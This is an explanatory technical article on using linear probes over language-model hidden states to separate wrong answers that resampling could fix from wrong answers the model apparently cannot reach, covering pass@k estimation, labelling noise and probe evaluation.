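# Linear probes for telling sampling errors from inability in language model reasoning

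## Sampling errors, inability and linear probes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random, so it can answer a question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on the next. It gets other questions wrong on every attempt. A small body of research, most of it from 2026, examines whether these two kinds of error look different in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it writes) and whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier, can tell them apart.

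Suppose a model gets two word problems, A and B, wrong. An experimenter with the answer key runs the model 16 more times on each, and it answers A correctly 5 times and B never. Each attempt is a sample, meaning one complete answer generated with randomness on, and its full text, including the reasoning, is a trace. The original wrong answer to A is a recoverable error because at least one of k samples is correct. Here k is 16, though some studies instead require a minimum rate of correct samples. The original wrong answer to B is an unreached error because none of the k samples is correct.

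Can a probe distinguish A from B using only the model's activations during the first wrong attempt at each question? The 32 extra samples supply the labels, but the probe can't use them to make its predictions. Such a probe would be useful because 16 more samples take roughly 16 times the computation, and outside an experiment there is usually no answer key to grade them with.

### How a model samples an answer

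Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. For example, if three candidate tokens have z equal to 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. This limit is called greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

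Small risks of error add up over a long trace. Suppose question A requires ten decisions, the model chooses correctly 89 per cent of the time at each, and any wrong choice ruins the answer. The model then answers correctly in 0.89^10, or 31 per cent, of its samples, which is about 5 in 16. On question B, the model might favour a wrong branch so heavily that it hardly ever samples the right one. Drawing more samples does little in that case because, as *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes, methods that spend extra computation on repeated attempts succeed only when the model spreads its probability over diverse continuations.

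*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of Google's Gemma 3 27B answering questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. When asked who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*, the model correctly answers John Astin under greedy decoding, but sometimes answers Ted Cassidy at a non-zero temperature. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, it consistently answers *The Gangster*, but the answer key lists *The Kentuckian*. In the Matthau case, the model may lack the fact, or the question may be ambiguous, because "first movie" could mean either his first credited role or his first appearance on screen.

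### What a linear probe computes

A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a series of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. After each layer, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Because the calculation at each token draws on all the tokens before it, the hidden state at the end of a trace can reflect the question, the reasoning and the stated answer.

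Reading a model's hidden states takes little extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that the text so far fully determines a given model's hidden states, so a probe on them can never beat the best possible predictor from the text. But the hidden states may offer the same information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

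A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state with three entries, h = (1.2, 0.4, −1.0), weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.1, the weighted sum is 0.46, adding b gives 0.36, and the score is 0.59.

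The weights usually come from logistic regression. The experimenter collects hidden states with known labels y, say 1 for a recoverable error and 0 for an unreached one, and a computer searches for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)]. A score of 0.59 gives a loss of 0.53 if the label is 1 and 0.89 if it is 0, so the search pushes scores towards their labels. A probe has thousands of weights, often more than there are examples, so some w will fit almost any set of labels, including chance patterns. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions it was not fitted to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does both, but its probe predicts whether copying a hidden state from a reasoning trace into a run without reasoning will rescue the answer. Sadeghi and Becker also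 use a linear probe, but they compute w by formula from the average hidden state of each class and the spread within the classes.

A linear probe fits less than a larger network would, but it only computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it has little capacity to solve the problem itself. A good score therefore shows that the hidden state already encodes the information in an accessible form, though not that the model uses it.

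The usual measure of a probe's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Suppose a probe gives three recoverable errors the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unreached errors 0.5 and 0.2. The recoverable error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not mean that an error scored 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of being recoverable, and it does not supply a cutoff for acting on the score.

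### Why a correctness probe leaves the question open

Most probes in this literature are correctness probes, trained on labels that record only whether an answer is right or wrong. For example, in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicts whether the model's first program will pass its tests. The probe has an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for a predictor that uses only prompt length. But if the first program fails, the task is labeled a failure in the training data, whether the second program would have passed or no program ever would.

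An AUROC measures how well a score separates one pair of classes, so a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may not separate two kinds of error. Suppose a correctness probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, two recoverable errors 0.3 and 0.1, and two unreached errors 0.2 each. Its AUROC is 1 for right against wrong answers but 0.5, or chance level, for recoverable against unreached errors.

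*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows the same gap in a pair of traces. Qwen2.5-3B stated a confidence of 5 out of 5 in both, but an error probe gave the correct trace 0.004 and the wrong one 0.932. In the wrong trace, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week and got 7,800 instead of 1,820. This looks like a slip that another sample would avoid, but the probe only scores wrongness, so 0.932 doesn't show whether resampling would fix it.

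A correctness probe might plausibly still separate the two kinds of error if it reads a hidden state taken before the answer. The model answers questions like A correctly about a third of the time and never answers questions like B correctly, so a probe fitted to many such outcomes would probably score A higher. Once the model has stated a wrong answer, a good correctness probe should score that answer low for either question, and the difference between A and B may shrink or vanish.

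Subhnil and colleagues tested a correctness probe, a small transformer network rather than a linear probe, on wrong mathematical traces from two Qwen3 models. They counted a wrong trace as missed when the probe gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81 per cent of the traces in which the problem was solvable at the outset but one step put the answer out of reach. For problems that were out of reach from the start, its miss rate was within two percentage points of that, even though the model could have solved only the first kind. A probe meant to tell the two kinds apart therefore needs labels that distinguish them, and a fair test compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers.

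### Uncertain, within reach, unable

Three descriptions of a model are easy to confuse. A model is uncertain about a question when its samples disagree with one another. It has the answer within reach when a reasonable number of samples includes a correct one. It is unable when no reasonable way of asking would produce the correct answer. Checking for disagreement doesn't require an answer key, but checking whether the answer is within reach requires both an answer key and a fixed sampling procedure. No finite number of failures proves inability, because inability is a claim about all the attempts nobody made.

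In practice, a model's certainty can vary separately from its ability to produce the correct answer. If the 11 wrong samples on question A all give the same answer, the model is fairly steady and can still produce the correct answer. If the 16 samples on B give 16 different wrong answers, the model is as uncertain as it could be and has not produced the correct one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge and certainty as separate axes, which yields four kinds of wrong answer. The awkward kind is a confident error on a fact that the model can otherwise produce. Such errors are not rare. In one setting of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20 per cent of a Mistral model's wrong answers passed the threshold for high certainty.

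A model's failure to produce the correct answer does not prove inability either. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Inside-Out*. They drew 1,000 samples per question from three models on about 1,700 factual questions. On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. They then manually added the correct answer to the candidates and scored each candidate with a linear classifier on the model's hidden states. On 9 per cent of the questions, the correct answer scored highest even though the model had never produced it. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model lacked the information in those cases.

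Luck can cause the opposite problem by making inability look like sampling error. On a four-option question, 16 blind guesses will include the correct option 99 per cent of the time. Sadeghi and Becker, who draw six answers per question, are careful to say that their labels record whether a correct answer is reachable under the decoding they tested, not whether the model knows the fact.

An older distinction separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the thing predicted. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to single tokens. A model that is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, because there is one right continuation, while uncertainty after "Vänern is" is appropriate because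 many continuations are good. The paper used a larger model to label the small model's uncertainty. It counted the uncertainty as epistemic where the small model was unsure and the large one nearly certain, and as roughly aleatoric where both were unsure. In a test that left out borderline tokens, a linear probe on LLaMA 7B separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.54 for the best cutoff on the small model's own uncertainty. The labels are rough, since the aleatoric class also includes tokens that depend on facts neither model has.

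The distinction between recoverable and unreached errors doesn't match the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well. A question with a single correct answer has no inherent randomness, so uncertainty about it is epistemic for both A and B. Ahdritz and colleagues make nearly the same point about question answering in general. A model can also give the same wrong answer almost every time to a question it can sometimes solve. If 15 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer and one is correct, the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of their spread, is 0.34 bits, compared with 4 bits for 16 different answers. The model then appears confident even though the error is recoverable.

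Taparia and colleagues replace the older two-way division of uncertainty with three sources: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding. Of the three, decoding randomness comes closest to what makes an error recoverable, but it predicts reasoning errors poorly. Disagreement among five samples predicted wrong answers from Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They graded answers by word overlap, which suits names better than numerical answers, so the GSM8K figure warrants some caution.

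### What the distinction decides

The obvious remedy for a recoverable error is to sample again, provided that something can pick out the correct answer when it appears. For an unreached error, further samples mostly produce more wrong answers, so it makes more sense to look the answer up, ask for help or abstain. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe's estimate of success to decide when a small model asks a stronger one for help.

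Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how much the choice of remedy matters. They compared questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions that it always answered correctly under a neutral prompt but got wrong under an altered one. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors in the second group, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2 per cent of those in the first. Question A, solved about a third of the time, lies somewhere between these two extremes.

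The distinction also matters for retraining. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples can strengthen only the traces the model produces. It has five good traces to strengthen for question A but none for question B, so progress on B has to come from new data or a better teacher.

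## How repeated sampling labels a wrong answer

A probe learns from the labels that repeated sampling supplies, so any flaw in the sampling or grading carries over to the probe.

The experimenter chooses a prompt, a temperature, a maximum trace length and a number of samples k, then runs the model k times on every question. A program extracts the final answer from each trace. For example, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tell their models to finish with the words "The answer is" and search the trace for that phrase. A grader then compares the answer with the answer key. In mathematics, the grader is usually a program that checks for a match. Their paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, uses factual questions, and a name or date can be written in several ways, so a second language model grades the answers using a list of accepted variants.

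If c of the k samples are correct, c/k estimates the success rate p, the probability that one sample on this question ends in the correct answer. The experimenter sets the correct traces aside and gives each wrong trace the label of its question. On question A from the earlier example, the original attempt and 11 of the 16 samples are wrong, so 12 traces get the label "recoverable". On question B, all 17 traces are wrong and get the label "unreached". Harder questions produce more wrong traces, so they make up more of the data unless the experimenter keeps only one trace per question, as Sok and colleagues do with the model's greedy answer.

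### Estimating pass@k

Over a whole set of questions, researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If p were known, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since it isn't, Sok and colleagues use an estimator from a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues. It needs n samples, with n at least as large as k, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

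C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces that are all wrong. The second divided by the first is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. For question A, with n = 16 and c = 5, there are 1,820 ways to choose four traces, and 330 of them contain only wrong ones. The unbiased estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 330/1,820, or 0.82. Putting 5/16 into the simpler formula gives 0.78, and that formula is too low on average.

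When k equals n, the estimator can only be 1 (if any sample is correct) or 0 (if none is). Averaging these values over a thousand questions gives a good estimate of the model's overall performance, but the value for a single question only records whether at least one sample happened to be correct. A probe usually has to predict this single-question value.

### How often the label misleads

A question with success rate p gets no correct answer in k samples with probability (1 − p)^k. This is how often a question that the model can solve ends up in the unreached class, and the table gives it for several values.

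| Success rate p | k = 5 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Sixteen samples are enough for questions like A but not for questions that the model solves once in 20 attempts. For a question that it solves once in 100 attempts, the experimenter needs about 300 samples to bring the risk of getting no correct answer below 5 per cent.

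The same formula shows that a run of failures is weak evidence of inability. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/k, the highest success rate that is still plausible after k straight failures at the usual 95 per cent level. For k = 64 this is just under 5 per cent. For question B, with 16 failures, the exact figure is 17 per cent, so the model might solve B about once in six attempts and have failed all 16 by chance.

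These misses also limit how well any probe can score. Suppose 500 wrong answers come from questions with p = 0 and another 500 from questions with p = 0.05. After 16 samples, about 220 of the questions with p = 0.05 will have produced no correct answer, so they are put in the unreached class with the 500 that have p = 0. A probe that predicted p exactly would score the 280 recoverable errors above those 500 but tie them with the other 220, giving an AUROC of about 0.85. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on this data would therefore be only about 0.10 below the highest score it could be expected to reach.

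Guessing causes the opposite error. On four-option questions, six blind guesses include a correct answer 82 per cent of the time, and 16 almost always do. With ten options, the chance is 47 per cent for six guesses and 81 per cent for 16. Drawing more samples makes missed abilities rarer but lucky correct answers more common, so no choice of k eliminates both errors.

The form of the question matters as much as k. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted questions whose answers the OLMo 2 models could not have learned from their training data. They took multiple-choice questions about events after the models' release, rewrote them without the options, and kept only those that none of three models answered correctly in 11 attempts each (33 in total). With the options restored, the same models picked the correct one 33 to 44 per cent of the time. Some of that is guesswork, and some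 may come from ruling out implausible options. Ye and colleagues warn that their filter selects for questions these models fail, so the remaining set doesn't represent questions about recent events in general.

### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest label counts an error as recoverable if any sample is correct. Sok and colleagues use it with 16 samples, and Sadeghi and Becker use a six-answer version on PopQA, a collection of factual questions. This label has no threshold to choose, but it treats a question with one correct sample the same as one with 15, and a single lucky guess or grading mistake can change it.

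Some studies set a minimum success rate instead. Work on long mathematical traces, for example, applies a threshold of 0.1 to rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a point partway through a trace. A threshold excludes isolated flukes if it is well above the guessing rate. If the threshold is eight correct samples out of 16, random guessing on four-option questions passes only 3 per cent of the time. But question A, with five correct samples, would then fall in the same class as B. Labels are also unstable for questions near the threshold. With 16 samples, a threshold of 0.1 requires at least two correct ones, so a question with a true success rate of exactly 0.1 is labelled recoverable only about half the time.

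A probe can also predict the rate c/k itself, so training needs no cutoff. The target is still noisy, since for p = 0.3 and 16 samples the estimate is typically off by about 0.11, but an error of that size no longer flips a label. Anyone deciding whether to resample or look the answer up must still choose a cutoff later.

The last design keeps only questions with no correct samples and questions with many. The never-correct and always-correct groups of Simhi, Herzig and colleagues come close to this design. The labels become much cleaner, but the test becomes easier than the real task, because a deployed probe would also have to classify the questions in between. An AUROC from this design is therefore not comparable with one from the full range of questions. The questions with the clearest "recoverable" label also supply the fewest errors to study. A question with p = 0.9, for example, yields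 on average fewer than two wrong traces in 16 samples.

### Settings that move questions between classes

The success rate depends on the prompt, the temperature and the length limit as well as the model. Changing any of the first three can switch a question's label between sampling error and inability, even though the model's weights stay the same.

Lower temperatures make samples more alike, so a model whose most likely answer is wrong repeats it more often. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, drew four samples per question from Qwen-2.5-3B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. All four samples were wrong for 67 questions at a temperature of 0.7 and for 82 at 0.3. Higher temperatures help only up to a point, because each unlikely token can also introduce an error into a sound reasoning trace.

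The prompt can matter more than the temperature. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Google's Gemma 3 models, once asking for only the answer and once asking the model to reason first. In models with at least 1 billion parameters, pass@16 was clearly higher with reasoning. Many questions would therefore be labelled unreached under the answer-only prompt but recoverable under the reasoning prompt.

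Length limits can only increase the number of questions that look unreached. A trace that runs out of tokens before it states an answer counts as wrong, so a question that needs a long solution can look unreached even if the model could solve it with more tokens. Sok and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for reasoning on short factual questions, and Zhou and colleagues allowed 2,048 on mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allowed 16,384 for harder mathematics.

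A grader can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, one author checked 200 of the grader's verdicts and found that 93 per cent were right. Of the 14 mistakes, 13 were rejections of correct answers, such as "1776" where the key had the full date, 4 July 1776, or "114,000" for 114,194. Such rejections usually aren't random. A model that always writes "1776" is rejected every time, so a question that it answers perfectly looks unreached. Random rejections would do little harm, since question A would have to lose all five of its correct samples to change class. The check found only one false acceptance, but the any-success label is very sensitive to this kind of mistake. If a grader wrongly accepted 1 per cent of wrong answers at random, about 15 per cent of the questions the model always gets wrong would show a success within 16 samples.

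### Questions that six samples missed

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a question with no correct samples is too hard for the model. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B) and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Each model answered each question six times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 5 and 8 per cent of questions on GSM8K, and between 29 and 44 per cent on MATH, had no correct sample.

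They then ran each model deterministically six times on every question. One run used ordinary greedy decoding. In the other five, they replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 26 before the model began its answer, and then decoded greedily. The replacements carried no information about the solution. They were a vector of zeros, random noise scaled to the size of the original vector, a random unit vector, the original vector with its entries shuffled, and the hidden state of the beginning-of-text token.

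On the two mathematics sets, the six deterministic runs together solved 10.3 to 22.9 per cent of the questions that all six samples had missed, counting a question as solved if at least one run answered it correctly. Greedy decoding alone solved at most 6 per cent of them. With Mistral-Nemo on MATH, all six samples missed the same 435 questions, of which greedy decoding solved 16 and the six runs together solved 64. On MMLU-Pro the six runs together solved 25 to 29 per cent, but blind guesses succeed so often there that the mathematics figures are better evidence.

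One of the recovered problems is to count the ways a mother can arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table if the two green ones must not touch. Qwen-2.5-3B got it wrong in all six samples. Greedy decoding and the run with random noise both reached the correct answer, 588, by counting 756 circular arrangements and subtracting the 168 in which the green plates are adjacent. The run with zeros treated the plates as distinct objects and answered 282,240. A less convincing recovered item is a GSM8K question about the difference between two hourly wages. The answer key has $20, although all the wages in the question are between $10 and $12, with a stated gap of $1.50. Two perturbed runs matched the key, but this is not evidence of ability because the key is faulty.

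Zhou and colleagues found that moving the perturbation to layer 2, 13 or 32 made little difference on GSM8K with Qwen-2.5-3B. Different kinds of perturbation mostly rescued different questions. For any two kinds, at most 47 per cent of the questions that either rescued were rescued by both. When they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, the deterministic runs recovered 32 per cent of the missed questions instead of 21. They conclude that sampling systematically misses some questions that a different kind of variation can recover.

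The experiment lacks a control that draws six more ordinary samples on the missed questions. By the (1 − p)^k formula, a question with p = 0.1 fails six times in a row 53 per cent of the time, so further sampling should recover some of these questions too. Zhou and colleagues drew up to nine samples for another comparison, and the extra samples did solve some missed questions. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, two further samples solved 21 of the 291 missed questions, while greedy decoding and two perturbed runs together solved 22. With Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, three further samples solved 70 and three deterministic runs solved 66. With Mistral-Nemo on MMLU-Pro, the further samples solved 45 and the deterministic runs solved 55.

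A like-for-like test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Replacing one sample with one perturbed run, with the same compute, reduced missed questions by an average of 1.66 per 1,000. This suggests that a perturbed run is about as useful as another sample, or slightly more so. The experiment does show that many questions missed by six samples are not beyond a model, but it gives much weaker evidence that sampling systematically misses a particular kind of question. Zhou and colleagues limit their claim to an edited model, and don't say that the unmodified one would reach these answers in normal use. Even after two more perturbed runs, 66 to 88 per cent of the missed questions remained unsolved.

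### Whether a rare success shows ability

If six samples are too few, an experimenter can draw hundreds, but the unreached class then shrinks dramatically. According to *MATH-Beyond* (2025), many openly available base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions or reason) solve nearly all of MATH-500 and of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, given 1,024 attempts per question. Labelling errors this way would leave almost no unreached errors on those tests. It is still an open question whether one success in a thousand attempts should count as ability.

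Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues infer that the training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it even loses some. An error can therefore be recoverable for a base model and unreached for the trained model derived from it, so labels don't transfer from one to the other.

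This argument depends on the rare successes coming from correct reasoning. A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and with enough attempts it probably will. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. To check for this problem, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind the rarest successes. Their base model had solved 25 GSM8K questions in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one trace contained correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five questions out of six, excluding one ambiguous case.

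Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

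Their theory also shows how a large k can mislead. Let r be the probability that a trace reasons correctly, α the probability that correct reasoning ends in the correct answer, and β the same probability for faulty reasoning. The success rate is then

p = rα + (1 − r)β

Suppose the model never reasons correctly about a question, so r = 0, but its faulty traces reach the right answer 1 per cent of the time. Sixteen samples would usually contain no right answers, but 1,024 would almost certainly contain at least one. The label "recoverable" would then be correct by definition but misleading, because the model reaches the right answer only by luck.

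Neither side's evidence settles how common this is. Yue and colleagues read the traces by hand, but for only about 30 questions. Wen and colleagues checked far more traces with an automatic judge, whose reliability they confirmed by hand, but even a reliable judge is likely to make a mistake somewhere when k is large. If it wrongly approved one faulty trace in a thousand, a question with no valid solution would still have a 64 per cent chance of passing after 1,024 attempts. The GSM8K reading suggests that lucky answers are uncommon on easy problems. The AIME sample has only six questions, so the matter is still open there. Labels from 16 samples are less exposed to this problem than labels from 1,024. An experimenter who needs a large k can reduce the problem by requiring several successes, or by reading the traces that reached the right answer when there are only one or two.

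### A check that does not rely on sampling

Sok and colleagues provide the best evidence that the labels are not mostly due to luck, despite the many sources of error. They compared labels from sampling with the result of a different intervention. They took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding, wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply, and let the model continue greedily. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the first token would give away the whole answer.

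Across 16 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the single token corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of the errors. For two of the models, Sok and colleagues also drw 16 reasoning samples per question and split the errors into recoverable ones, where at least one sample was correct, and unreached ones, where none was. With Llama-3.1 8B, the token corrected 59.9 per cent of the 2,745 recoverable errors and 26.6 per cent of the 1,883 unreached ones. With Llama-3.1 70B, the figures were 61.0 and 33.8 per cent. The token was thus about twice as likely to correct a recoverable error as an unreached one, even though it involves no random sampling or written reasoning.

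Several controls show that giving away information can't be the whole reason the correct first token helps, although someone who knows only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might well guess Paris. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models. A neutral opening phrase had almost no effect. Sok and colleagues also paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question its own first token and its partner's, matched for the probability the model had assigned them. The four models they tested continued the correct token with more confidence in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, against 50 by chance, so something in the models favours the right answer even when they don't produce it.

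The comparison is still an imperfect test of the label. An answer with few plausible alternatives is easier to complete from a hint and easier to hit in 16 attempts, so part of the difference may reflect how guessable the questions are. The same grader also judged both outcomes. If the answer key is too strict, the grader may reject correct answers both in the 16 attempts and after the hint, which exaggerates the agreement between the label and the hint result.

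The one-token hint corrected roughly three in ten errors in the unreached class. The token may have supplied information that the model lacked, or the model may already have been able to reach the answer, but too rarely for 16 samples to show it. Either way, a probe trained on these labels learns to predict the outcome of 16 attempts.

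## How a probe at the final answer is trained and tested

After using repeated sampling to label the wrong traces, the experimenter finds the stated answer in each one, picks a token there and records its hidden states. The experimenter then chooses a layer, fits the probe's weights and tests it on new questions. Testing is the hardest part to get right, because the label describes a question while the hidden state comes from a single trace.

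### Choosing the token

Suppose a trace ends with "The answer is 588." and then an invisible marker that closes the model's turn. The experimenter could read the hidden state at the last token of "588", at the full stop or at the closing marker. The model has processed the whole answer by each of these points, so any of the three hidden states can reflect it. The last answer token differs from trace to trace, so its hidden state also depends on which digits the model wrote there. Reading the full stop or the marker removes some of that variation because these tokens are the same in every trace. But if the model keeps writing after its answer, the end of the trace may be far from the answer.

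*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the last answer token. Its software strips the closing marker and any final full stop so that this token belongs to the number or name. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hidden states at the end of a response are often noisy because models drift or repeat themselves. It cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes did substantially better at the exact answer tokens. Finding those tokens requires an answer key or a second language model, so *Automatic Layer Selection* reads the last token of the first sentence instead. This works for short factual replies but not for reasoning traces, which usually give the answer last.

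The rule for picking the token should not use the answer key. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that an earlier version of the work did use it. To keep the correct number out of the probe's input, Kirin cut each GSM8K trace at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so where the text ended depended on the label the probe had to predict. The final-answer line also often only repeats a conclusion. In Kirin's synthetic logic task, 56 per cent of 1,557 answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe that reads the text just above it may be checking an answer instead of forecasting one.

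### Choosing the layer and fitting the probe

The experimenter runs the model once over the prompt and trace and saves the chosen token's hidden state after every layer. A model with 36 layers gives 36 vectors per trace, and each layer gets its own probe. The software first rescales every entry of the hidden state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. It then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

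Experimenters usually choose the layer and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the training questions into, say, five parts, fit a probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) keeps the layer with the highest average AUROC. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also search over the token position.

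The best layer's score tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores. If 30 layers carried no signal and gave independent estimates with a standard error of 0.05, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the experimenter still needs test questions that influenced none of the choices. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.918 on 100 problems but only 0.724 on 200 new ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the score rose from 0.703 to 0.811, so with so few problems chance can also make the cross-validated score too low.

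### A worked example with intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes at answer positions. They used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. These models often produce an answer, express doubt about it and try again, so a single trace can contain several intermediate answers.

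Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk, if there was one, and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token, which can come some way after the answer.

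The probe was a small neural network with 0, 16 or 32 hidden units, and it was linear when it had 0. Zhang and colleagues kept the smallest network from the ten settings with the best validation accuracy. The chosen network was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Their random split could put chunks from the same problem in both the training and validation data, but the test problems were separate.

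With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test set had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Accuracy is harder to interpret. The Llama model's probe classified 80 per cent of the MATH test chunks correctly, but 77 per cent of the training chunks contained a correct answer, so always predicting "correct" would probably have done nearly as well.

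Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the scores can be read as probabilities. To compute expected calibration error, they grouped predictions with similar scores, took the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a group's average score is 0.80 and 75 per cent of its answers are correct, the gap is 0.05. The error was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations. Calibration transferred to other datasets less well than ranking did. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe.

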